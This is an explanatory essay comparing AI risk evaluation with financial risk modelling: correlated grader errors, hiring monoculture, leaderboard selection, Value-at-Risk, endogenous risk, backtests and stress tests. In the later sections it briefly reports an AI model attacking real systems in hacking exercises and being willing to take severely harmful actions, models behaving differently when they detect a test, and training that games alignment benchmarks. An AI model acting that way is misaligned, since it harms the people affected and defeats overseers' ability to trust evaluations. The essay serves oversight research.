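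Gorbett and colleagues tested the common advice to choose a grader from a different model family. They trained simple programs called probes to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring a pair's errors is much more informative than knowing which companies made the models.

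They also developed a check that needs no answer key. A tester gives both models two contradictory claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The rate of shared errors on false claims is at least the proportion of such cases. The check can't detect the worst kind of agreement, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Models that rarely contradict themselves may therefore pass the check and still share many errors.

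### Forecasts and trades

People also ask models to predict events, when no one can check the answers yet. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate probabilities for 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula for panels, three such models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the correlation.

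The figure is less alarming than it looks because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so two forecasters' errors on a question both include the same outcome. If half the events happened and two people who knew nothing gave independent answers that varied by about 10 percentage points around 50%, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.96. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but a fair comparison would need human and model forecasts of the same questions.

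Spiro then examined whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The Metaculus community's forecasts had moved towards both the models' answers and the truth. After allowing for the movement towards the truth, Spiro found no significant influence from the models. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out such an effect. Metaculus forecasters are also much more accurate than these models and have little reason to copy them, though less experienced users might.

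Evidence about trading is thinner. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary by Sury, a finance academic at the University of Texas, relies mainly on research that Alejandro Lopez-Lira presented to European regulators in 2025. Lopez-Lira found that trading agents built on similar models react to similar market signals in correlated ways. Sury expects that dozens of funds using the same few models and news feeds would end up with the same positions, a version of the crowded trades seen in past market crises. But this prediction applies to funds that let models choose their trades. The large funds Sury describes mostly use models to read documents, flag anomalies and draft reports, and people still make the decisions.

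### Employers that use the same screening tool

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that when systems share components, each person will tend to get the same result from all of them. If one employer's software wrongly rejects a job applicant, every other employer's software could then reject that applicant too.

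*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers that all used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. The software recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, and employers usually reject those applicants without further review. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended against 4% of them all ten times. If each recommendation were independent and made at the average rate, this would happen to about one person in 6,000.

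The tool's design explains some of the overlap. Several companies sometimes used the same model, so a rejection from one guaranteed a rejection from the others. Pymetrics also reused each applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad performance could count against their later applications.

Some applicants may also have been poorly suited to every job they chose, so separate human recruiters might have rejected them too. To check, Bommasani and colleagues calculated how each applicant would have scored for every position. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one model. In a more realistic simulation, applicants needed to submit 25 applications for the chance that all were rejected to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. Differences in ability could still explain part of that gap.

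The study also shows how a good average can hide failures at individual employers. Across all positions, the software recommended Black applicants 90% as often as white applicants, which is above the 80% threshold that US regulators use as a warning sign. But about 11% of individual positions fell significantly below that threshold for Black applicants, even after a correction for testing so many positions.

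### When a shared model improves results

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics overstate the harm of sharing an algorithm. If 90 employers each have one job and 100 people apply, ten people will not get one whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. If they share one, the first employer hires the top-ranked applicant, the second hires the next, and so on, so an applicant rejected by one employer may still be hired by another. A single algorithm is also easier to check for discrimination.

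This argument depends on employers filling a fixed number of jobs. It doesn't apply if each employer accepts everyone above a certain score. It also doesn't apply to safety checks, because when a shared filter misses a dangerous request, there is no later check to correct the mistake.

The results of hiring simulations by Kim and colleagues depended on which of these assumptions they made. When 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants, using language models chosen at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms' choices had been independent. But when each firm had one job to fill, successful applicants got jobs they liked better if all firms used the same model, because they had more offers to choose from. Firms hired the best applicants when they used the newest models, even though those models' errors overlapped more than those of randomly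 chosen models.

Accuracy can outweigh independence in safety checks too. If two independent checkers each miss 20% of problems, 4% of problems get past both. If two better checkers each miss 5%, only 2.6% get past both, even with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses. When Gorbett and colleagues replaced models' written answers with probes, the share of false claims that both members of a pair accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers, so the whole improvement came from better accuracy.

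The benefit can disappear for people who rely on second opinions. Suppose each hospital uses a different diagnostic model that misses 2% of tumours, and the misses are independent. If all the hospitals switch to one model that misses 1%, patients who visit one hospital are better off, but for a patient who visits two, the chance that both hospitals miss a tumour rises from 0.04% to 1%. Hedden and Raghavan agree that diverse algorithms provide more information than one algorithm of similar quality. They suggest combining many algorithms into one shared algorithm, which could perform at least as well, but they are unsure whether this is practical.

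### Choosing the best score

Crowding can also affect tests, because many developers tune their models to the same public leaderboard and publish their best result. Suppose a developer makes ten equally good variants of a model and tests each with a standard error of one point. The highest of the ten scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average, by luck alone. With 27 variants, the excess is about 2 points. With ten variants, the usual 95% confidence interval for the winner contains its true score only 78% of the time.

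This calculation assumes each variant's luck is independent. If all ten answer the same questions, an easy set raises every score without favoring any variant. If this shared luck makes up half the variance, choosing the best variant adds 1.1 points.

The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that a few large companies could test many variants privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Large companies also received far more of the site's data, which they could use to tune their models to its users' tastes.

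The site's operators replied that real variants differ in quality, so a developer who picks the highest scorer is partly picking the best model. They also said that they publish scores only for models that companies release. If the variants' true quality varies as much as the measurement error, the highest scorer of ten will be about 2.2 points above the average variant, with half of that gap due to quality and half due to luck. New votes after release can remove the half due to luck, provided that the published score doesn't keep giving much weight to the old votes.

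New votes can't correct the ranking of a variant that users prefer for the wrong reasons, which is an example of Goodhart's law. They also don't help if the developer releases a different model from the one users voted on. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second on the site. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when the operators added it.

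Huang, Shen and colleagues later found, in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first. They chose the votes with the largest effect, so this doesn't mean that the original ranking was wrong. But when the lead is that narrow, a developer with several variants could gain first place by luck.

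Researchers face the same problem when they compare a panel with its "best single judge", because they often choose that judge using the same questions they use for the comparison. In one of Kohli's other datasets, the best of nine judges scored 84.2% on 1,000 items and the panel scored 77.7%. Choosing the best of nine equally good judges would add at most about 1.7 points by luck, so most of the 6.5-point difference is probably real. Choosing the judge on one set of questions and scoring it on another would remove the doubt.

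## The record of financial risk models and the lessons that carry over

Banks dealt with rare losses, feedback and shared errors long before AI developers did. Since the 1990s they have used statistical models to estimate how much they could lose on a bad day. Markets produce a result every trading day, so researchers can compare thousands of these estimates with the actual results.

### Value-at-Risk and expected shortfall

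*Value-at-Risk* (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is $1 million, it should lose more than $1 million on about one trading day in 100, or two to three days a year. *Expected shortfall* is the average loss on those worst days.

Suppose two traders each lose more than $1 million on 10 days out of 1,000. The first loses $1.1 million every time. The second loses $1.1 million nine times and $100 million once. Both have a 99% VaR of about $1 million, but the first trader's expected shortfall is $1.1 million and the second's is about $11 million.

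VaR can even make a concentrated portfolio look safer than a diversified one. *The Emperor has no Clothes* (Daníelsson, 2001) gives an example with $100 bonds, each of which has a 1% chance of becoming worthless and otherwise earns $2. For an investor who buys 100 different bonds, the 95% VaR is $106, which is the loss from three defaults minus the interest on the other 97. An investor who puts the same money into one bond has a 99% chance of earning $200, so the 95% VaR shows no loss, despite a 1% chance of losing $10,000. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, ranks the two correctly, at about $152 for the first investor and $1,840 for the second.

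VaR has these flaws, but it is easy to calculate and explain. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, made it the foundation of its market risk rules.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Daníelsson tested four common methods of forecasting VaR on daily data from the 1990s, with about 2,500 forecasts for each asset. At the 99% level, losses should have exceeded VaR about 25 times. The *violation ratio* is the actual number of breaches divided by the expected number, and it should be close to 1. A higher ratio means the method understated the risk.

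One standard method assumes that returns follow a normal distribution and updates its estimate of volatility every day. Its ratio of actual to expected breaches ranged from 0.37 for US government bonds to 2.25 for Microsoft shares, and was 2.18 for Hong Kong's Hang Seng share index. The method had about 9 breaches for bonds and 56 for Microsoft, compared with an expected 25 for each. Even for the S&P 500 index of American shares, the ratio varied from 0.91 to 1.46 depending on how many days of past data the method used.

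Luck explains only part of this variation. Daníelsson treats a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 as acceptable. A perfect method's ratio would fall outside that range about 27% of the time, but 54 of the 72 published ratios (75%) did. All four methods also overstated the risk of bonds and understated the risk of Microsoft shares, so averaging them would not have removed those errors.

The normal method generally did best at the 95% risk level, while extreme value theory did best at 99.9%. The 99.9% result is weaker evidence, because 2,500 days should contain only 2.5 breaches at that level.

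Regulators also wanted forecasts of losses over ten days. A year of data has only 25 separate ten-day periods, far too few to estimate a one-in-100 loss, so most banks multiplied their one-day VaR by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. This rule assumes returns are normally distributed, independent and equally volatile every day, and none of these assumptions holds. For a bank with a one-day VaR of $1 million, Daníelsson considered ten-day figures of $1.5 million and $6 million equally plausible. AI testers risk a similar error if they measure how often single replies fail and calculate the failure rate of a long task as though its steps were independent.

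Daníelsson used off-the-shelf methods and acknowledged that a skilled risk manager could build a much more accurate model for a particular portfolio. But forecasting one asset at a time is easier than forecasting a whole bank's losses.

### When the forecasts diverge

*Model Risk of Risk Models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2014) measures how far apart the forecasts of six common methods can be for the same asset on the same day. The measure is the *risk ratio*, the highest VaR divided by the lowest. With a ratio of 5, for example, the lowest VaR might be $1 million and the highest $5 million. The table shows the average ratio from 1974 to 2012 and the highest daily ratio in four periods.

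| | Average | 1987 crash | 1998 Russian crisis | 2001 recession | 2008 crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 1.76 | 9.52 | 4.73 | 2.02 | 6.74 |
| JP Morgan (bank) | 1.88 | 10.38 | 3.33 | 2.31 | 6.90 |
| AIG (insurer) | 2.15 | 3.72 | 3.27 | 2.80 | 13.89 |

Comparing an average with a peak exaggerates the change, because every period has a highest day. Danielsson and colleagues therefore also compared the average ratio during each crisis with the average over the previous 12 months. The crisis average was significantly higher in 1987, 1998 and 2008.

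The researchers' column for VoxEU, an economics website, described ratios "often exceeding 10" in crises. That is true of many companies, but for half the companies in the sample the ratio never rose above 7.62. Even a ratio of 7 would leave a bank with little idea of how much capital it needs.

The methods diverge because they weight past days differently. One gives equal weight to each of the last 1,000 days, so a sudden crash barely changes its forecast at first. Another gives most of the weight to the last few weeks, so its forecast jumps. In calm periods the days are much alike, so the weights hardly matter and the methods agree. Selection may also contribute to this agreement, because banks would probably have rejected any method whose forecasts differed sharply from the others in ordinary times.

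Forecasts can be wrong even when the ratio is low. *Perceived and actual risk* (Danielsson, 2022) illustrates this with a hypothetical price bubble. As prices rise steadily, measured volatility and forecast risk fall, while the danger of a crash grows. After the crash, the forecasts shoot up, although much of the danger has passed. This explains why forecasts can be lowest just before a crisis. Danielsson's conclusion that the models are wrong in every state of the world goes too far, since some ratios in the 1990s survey were close to 1.

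### Endogenous risk

If a thousand banks forecast higher losses on an asset and sell it, the price falls and the losses become more likely, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. Economists call risk *endogenous* when it comes from the behaviour of the people in the market, and *exogenous* when it comes from outside, like an asteroid. Most financial risk models assume that all risk is exogenous.

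Suppose a fund must keep the VaR of a position at or below $2 million. When the VaR is 2% of the position, the fund can hold $100 million. If the VaR rises to 5%, it can hold only $40 million and has to sell the other $60 million. One fund can do this without much effect on the price. If 100 such funds use the same model and limit, they all have to sell at once, for a total of $6 billion. In this case of performative prediction, many forecasters act on the same forecast, and their sales make the price more volatile, which raises the VaR again and forces further sales.

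Daníelsson uses the crash of October 1987 as an early example. Although no regulation required it, many investors used *portfolio insurance*, a strategy of automatically selling share futures as prices fell. It had worked well when few others needed to sell. On October 19, American shares fell by about 23%, and the futures market stopped working properly because so many institutions attempted the same trades.

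By 1998 banks had adopted VaR, and most used similar models, often with similar limits. The models used data from five fairly calm years. When Russia defaulted on its debt, the volatility of some assets rose from 16 to 40. If VaR rises in proportion, a bank at its limit has to sell 60% of its position. Banks and funds sold risky assets at the same time, which made prices fall further and left few buyers.

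In August 2007, some hedge funds that used statistical models to choose shares suffered heavy losses within days. Khandani and Lo suggested that one or more large funds had sold quickly, which hurt other funds with similar holdings and made them sell too. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) attribute both that summer's stress and the 1987 crash to trading algorithms.

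The original losses behind the 2008 crisis were surprisingly small. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann, 2019) estimates that if half of American subprime borrowers (those with weak credit) had defaulted and lenders had recovered half the money, the loss would have been under $250 billion. The 1987 crash cost American investors about $600 billion, or $1.2 trillion in 2019 money, with almost no effect on the wider economy. But by 2008, banks had packaged the mortgages into complicated securities and sold them around the world with guarantees that few people had traced, and different regulators supervised different parts of the chain. When the mortgages failed, institutions could not tell which of their trading partners were in danger, so they hoarded cash and stopped lending.

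Danielsson and Uthemann explain the sudden change in behaviour with the "one day out of a thousand" problem. A bank tries to make a profit on 999 days and to survive on the other one. Data from the 999 days contain little information about what the bank will do on the day it is trying to survive.

Nobody can rerun these crises with more varied models to see how much that would have helped. Careful banks would have sold some assets in 1998 even without VaR limits. The evidence for endogenous risk is therefore stronger than the evidence that VaR rules in particular made any crisis worse.

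### What the models did well

The models were designed to manage ordinary trading, and Danielsson and colleagues acknowledge that failing in crises matters less for that purpose. A bank with 50 trading desks needs to notice when one of them is taking five times as much risk as the others. VaR can show this even if every figure is 30% too low, as long as the errors are similar across desks.

In 2002, Berkowitz and O'Brien found that the VaR forecasts of large American banks tended to be too cautious. Every method in Daníelsson's survey was too cautious about bonds. Such errors are costly because they tie up capital, but they are safer than underestimating risk.

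Problems arose when regulators used the same figure to protect the financial system. A bank's losses should exceed its 99% VaR 2.5 times a year, while a typical developed country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. If crises arrive independently, there is about a 9% chance that four years of a model's data include one. AI developers can make the same mistake. A test that accurately measures how often a chatbot invents facts is useful for choosing between two versions, but it gives little information about the chance of a catastrophe.

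### More than one estimate

Danielsson and colleagues recommend that forecasters publish confidence intervals and show how their results depend on the method. AI testers can do this with little extra work by applying several estimators to the same answers or fitting several tail shapes to the same scores.

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 are a small test of how much it would help to compare estimates from different methods. The replay forecast and the no-change forecast differed by a factor of 1.4 for hate and 6.5 for calculator hacking. Replay did worst on calculator hacking, so the wide spread there would have been a useful warning. But the rate observed after release was outside the range of the two forecasts in both cases, and also for lying about tools, needless confirmations and fabricated facts. These examples include some of the worst forecasts, so the usual record is probably better.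 They still show that a range of estimates isn't a confidence interval, because different methods can miss in the same direction, as all four did for Microsoft shares.

### Severity beyond the threshold

Most AI safety tests count failures, which is like counting how often losses exceed value at risk (VaR). If two coding agents each misbehave in 1% of tasks, they get the same score, even if one leaves untidy files and the other occasionally deletes a database. The equivalent of expected shortfall would be the average harm in each agent's worst 1% of tasks.

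This average is much harder to measure than the count. In the earlier example of failures with Pareto-distributed costs, the worst 1% each cost more than about $46,000, and their average cost is about $278,000. A sample of 1,000 failures would give a tester only ten observations for estimating that average. Many harms from AI also have no agreed price. A tester can avoid some of these problems by publishing the number of failures at each level of severity and describing the worst ones.

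In 2013 the Basel Committee proposed replacing 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall, calculated from overlapping ten-day periods. Danielsson and colleagues found that this would raise the average risk ratio for the S&P 500 from 1.76 to 2.63. Most of the increase came from the overlapping periods, which counted each extreme day ten times, and little came from the change to expected shortfall. An AI tester makes a similar mistake by treating ten variants of one prompt as ten independent tests.

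### Data from quiet periods

A record without serious incidents is reassuring only under the conditions in which it arose. In March 2026, METR, an independent research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed with Anthropic partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident (METR, 2026).

By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who knows only that six weeks have passed without an incident should expect about a 10% chance of another full year without one. METR had much more evidence than that, but the incident-free weeks themselves could provide little evidence about a failure that needs unusual circumstances, such as the hacking exercises in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems.

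A long quiet period can also make the period after it more dangerous. Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann cite the economist Hyman Minsky's remark that "stability is destabilising". Investors who see no danger take more risk, and companies may do the same with AI agents. After months without trouble, they might give an agent access to payments or stop checking its work, and the record from those months would no longer apply.

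Shared errors can also look weaker in good times. Daníelsson reports that the correlation between monthly returns on American and German shares was 8.6% when both markets rose and 52% when both fell. Selecting months in which both markets moved the same way changes the correlation by itself, but it would change it equally for rises and falls if returns were normally distributed. The difference suggests that diversification helps investors least in falling markets, when they need it most. Testers who measure the correlation between two AI models' mistakes on ordinary questions should therefore measure it again on difficult and hostile ones.

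### The danger of one required metric

Daníelsson's corollary to Goodhart's law is that "a risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes." One reason is that a bank can lower its VaR without reducing its risk. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of losing $10 million in a day and otherwise loses nothing. Its 99% VaR is $10 million. The bank then trades options to exchange this risk for a 0.9% chance of losing $30 million. Its VaR falls to zero because the loss now happens on fewer than 1% of days. But its expected shortfall rises from $10 million to $27 million, and its average loss also rises.

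Other measures have weaknesses too. Daníelsson suggested that if regulators wanted to set minimum capital requirements, simple ratios might work better than models. Yet Daníelsson and Uthemann note that some of the banks with the highest apparent capital before 2008 failed because that capital was insufficient or illusory.

AI developers can likewise improve a score without improving the model. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the models to game the benchmarks. If a law required every developer to pass the same benchmark, all would have a reason to tune their models to it, and the models' remaining failures might become more alike.

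Requiring several measures and regularly replacing some of the test cases is better than dropping common metrics, which would make companies hard to compare. AI testers have more freedom to make such changes than bank regulators do. Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann explain that financial rules must be transparent and consistent, which prevents regulators from making their responses unpredictable. An AI tester can publish what an evaluation measures and how it grades answers while keeping the prompts secret.

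### Validation by outsiders

Companies have reasons to believe their own favourable results, and they can also make honest mistakes. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a safety classifier and revised an earlier risk rating as a result. In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

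METR reviewed that second rating in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

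The disagreement about the reasons for the rating matters more than the agreement on the rating itself. If a model is safe because its training worked, a more capable successor may be safe too, but if it is safe because it can't do much harm, each increase in capability weakens the argument for safety.

The review also shows why outsiders need private evidence. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led METR to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But METR had access only to the internal version of the report, and described its review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's checks.

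METR had more access for its next assessment, but readers saw less of the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

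Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared evaluators who work inside AI companies with the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them.

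Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority to force changes. The charge that METR can't be independent fits less well with its published findings. In addition to the autumn reviews, METR concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. Legal powers aren't enough on their own, though. Before 2008, bank supervisors had both power and access, but they could examine only a small part of what banks reported, and each saw only part of the system.

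Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks that talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature because most are too vague to verify. Outside evaluators should instead produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. Publishing the evidence would also guard against crowding. If every company hired the same evaluator, a mistake in its methods could affect every assessment, and outsiders could find the mistake only if they had seen the evidence.

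### Where the comparison breaks down

A bank can usually use market prices to calculate each day's loss by that evening, so after a year it has about 250 results to compare with its forecasts. AI failures are harder to count. A user may never notice that a chatbot invented a fact, and someone who benefits from a harmful answer has no reason to report it. An estimate of the failure rate after release therefore depends on a grader that makes its own mistakes.

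AI testers have a big advantage over economists because they can rerun an event. Anthropic could recreate one of its hacking incidents many times, changing one clue at a time, to help separate the causes. Economists can't rerun October 1987 with half the investors following a different strategy, so financial historians can only argue about what caused the crash. The weakness of these AI experiments is that a model may detect the test and behave differently, whereas a bank's simulation doesn't change market prices.

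Experiments on one model also don't reproduce its interactions with millions of users and other companies' systems, which are the source of endogenous risk. A tester can simulate a thousand trading agents but has to assume how their owners will respond to a loss.

Finance and AI differ most in what happens after a failure. Banks hold capital to absorb unexpected losses. If a bank expects to lose at most $10 million and holds $30 million, it can survive a forecast that is wrong by a factor of three. But no reserve can undo a death or recall a dangerous design once people have copied it. Anthropic assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately in its August report. For irreversible threats, a developer can't rely on learning from breaches as banks do, because the first breach could be the catastrophe. It has to build in the safety margin beforehand, for example by limiting what the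 system can do.

AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) names four features that together set AI risk apart: it changes quickly, often involves an adversary, takes many forms, and falls on society as well as on the company responsible. Financial risk shares these features more than the list suggests, since traders look for ways around the rules and the public paid for much of the damage in 2008. The article recommends that AI companies, like banks, make a named person responsible for each type of risk and have these people meet regularly. That should help a company respond faster, but it would not reveal a weakness that several companies share.

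### Whether to put numbers on AI risk

Some researchers think AI risk needs to be quantified even though the data are poor. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that nobody can list all the events that need a probability, which is more basic than not knowing the probabilities. A regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is. Advanced AI may cause harms that nobody has thought of.

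Carpenter and colleagues borrow their solution from terrorism insurance. In 2024 the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning. No such attack had happened, but the details let insurers count the buildings and workers they covered. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write equally detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The groups would repeat the process to move more events from "unimagined" to "imagined but not yet observed".

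In the simplest version of their mathematics,

expected loss per year = events per year × average loss per event.

Suppose the underwriters estimate that one scenario has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $50 billion, and that another has a 1 in 100 chance and would cost $1 billion. The expected losses are $50 million and $10 million a year. An estimate based only on past events would be zero for both. Carpenter and colleagues show that, on their assumptions, adding scenarios gives better estimates than relying on history alone. They expect the process to curb both excessive fear and complacency, because it requires turning vague worries into specific chains of events that someone can examine.

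The underwriters have no record of AI catastrophes against which to check their probabilities. If the first probability above is ten times too high, the expected loss falls to $5 million and the second scenario becomes more important. Detailed stories can also bias the underwriters, because each added detail makes a story less probable but often more convincing. Keeping the writers and underwriters apart may reduce this bias, though the underwriters still have to read the stories.

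Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that anyone can assign probabilities to how banks will react to future rules or stress, because the banks themselves probably don't know. Cotra similarly doubts that AI developers can confidently limit the risk even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve their successors will suddenly become far more powerful.

Leaving out numbers doesn't remove the problem, though. Anthropic's August report relies on phrases such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". If one reader takes "unlikely" to mean 5% and another 20%, they can agree with every sentence and still disagree about the total risk. For a catastrophe that requires two independent unlikely events, the first reader would calculate a probability of 0.25% and the second 4%, which is 16 times higher. Numbers would at least make that disagreement visible.

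They can also be useful when the starting probability is very uncertain. If a safeguard would stop half of the attacks in a scenario, it halves the expected loss whether the original chance was one in 100 or one in 100,000. A developer can therefore compare two safeguards against the same threat without knowing how likely the threat is. To decide whether the better safeguard is enough to justify a release, the developer still needs to estimate that probability.

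## Backtests and stress tests

A *backtest* checks numerical risk estimates by comparing past forecasts with what then happened. A *stress test* examines a system under chosen severe conditions, whatever their probability. Bank regulators have used both for decades, and economists have worked out why some of the regulators' tests failed.

### The Basel backtest

The standard rule for banks comes from the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Each day a bank's model forecasts a 99% Value-at-Risk, the loss the bank should exceed on only one day in 100. If the day's loss is larger, the bank records an exception. Every quarter it counts the exceptions over the past 12 months (about 250 trading days). An accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions over that period.

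A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, and its supervisor normally does nothing. Five to nine exceptions put it in the yellow zone, where the supervisor asks for more information about the model and usually raises the capital requirement. Ten or more put it in the red zone and almost certainly mean that something is wrong with the model. The current version of the rule, the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, sets the multiplier that helps determine a bank's capital at 1.5 in the green zone, 1.7 after five exceptions and 2 in the red zone.

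The table shows how often a model falls in each zone, given the true share of days on which losses stay within its forecast.

| True coverage | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of leaving the green zone by chance alone. A model with 98% coverage has exceptions twice as often as it should, yet still has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone. Moving the boundary to seven exceptions would cut false alarms to 1.4%, but the 98% model would then pass 76.4% of the time. The Committee chose three zones because no single boundary keeps both errors low.

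If returns follow a normal distribution, a bank model meant to have 99% coverage understates Value-at-Risk by about 12% when its actual coverage is 98%, and by about 19% when it is 97%. Heavy tails would make these errors larger.

These probabilities assume that exceptions are independent. In a crisis, a bank whose model adjusts slowly can have five exceptions in one week, and the rule penalizes it the same as a bank with five exceptions spread over a year. The rule also counts each bank separately, so it can't detect crowding. Twenty banks with four exceptions each are all in the green zone, even if their exceptions all fell on the same four days.

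Banks have to run the backtest twice. One version uses the day's actual profit or loss, and the other calculates what the bank would have made or lost if it had kept the previous evening's portfolio unchanged. The second is a cleaner test of the model because it leaves out fees and trades made during the day. The bank's result is the larger of the two exception counts.

### The same check at one in 100,000

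If an AI developer forecasts that a model will misbehave in one reply in 100,000, checking 250 replies would be a poor test of that forecast. Even if the true rate were 100 times higher, the check would have a 78% chance of finding no failures.

The developer has to grade 250,000 replies to have 2.5 expected failures, the same number as in the Basel rule. If five or more failures trigger a flag, the error rates are almost the same as for banks. A correct forecast is flagged 10.9% of the time, and a forecast of half the true rate is not flagged 44.0% of the time. Reducing both errors to 5% takes about 1.57 million replies, with a flag at 23 failures. A bank would need about six years of trading days to tell 98% coverage from 99% with the same confidence, while a chatbot that gives a million replies a day produces enough data in less than two days.

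For a popular product, grading replies is harder than collecting them. One false alarm in 100,000 replies would double the failure count, but people can read every flagged reply because there will be only a few dozen. To find the failures that the grader missed, they would have to read a huge number of ordinary replies.

A backtest captures feedback because the replies come from real users of the released model. But those replies are only available after release, which is too late to prevent a failure that would be unacceptable even once.

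### Stress tests with set scenarios

In a stress test, the tester creates or simulates the rare event instead of waiting for it. The designs differ in which problem they address and what the tester learns.

| Design | Main problem addressed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set scenario | Rarity | The damage if the scenario happens |
| Reverse stress test | Rarity | Conditions that would cause a chosen failure |
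| Automated search | Rarity | Proof that a failure exists |
| Many rounds with adapting users | Feedback | The trend in failures, given assumptions about users |
| Shared-model failure | Crowding | Whether the backups can cope |
| Staged release | Feedback, on a small scale | A failure rate in real use |

The best-known set scenarios are those of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. According to its *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications*, Federal Reserve staff write a scenario, build or choose models of how banks lose money, and collect detailed data from each bank. They then calculate how each bank would fare and use the result to help set its capital requirement. RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026) describes the 2026 scenario, in which unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by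 39%. The test covered 32 banks.

A bank's *stress capital buffer* is the fall in its capital ratio under the scenario plus a year of planned dividends. If the ratio would drop from 12% to 9%, and the dividends equal 0.5% of the bank's risk-weighted assets, the buffer is 3.5%. The bank must hold this capital on top of the 4.5% minimum.

The scenario fixes the path of house prices beforehand, so it leaves out the further fall in prices that would follow if many banks reacted to their losses by selling. Because all the banks face the same shock, the test is better than separate tests at revealing a common weakness, but it is no better at showing how the banks would add to one another's losses.

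A stress test does not measure the probability of its scenario, so the tester has to get that number from another source. Anthropic's re-creation of the most serious hacking incident worked like a stress test, and Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. That would mean 8 such actions in 100,000 uses if similar circumstances arose in one use in 10,000, but 8 in 100 million if they arose in one use in 10 million.

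### Reverse stress tests

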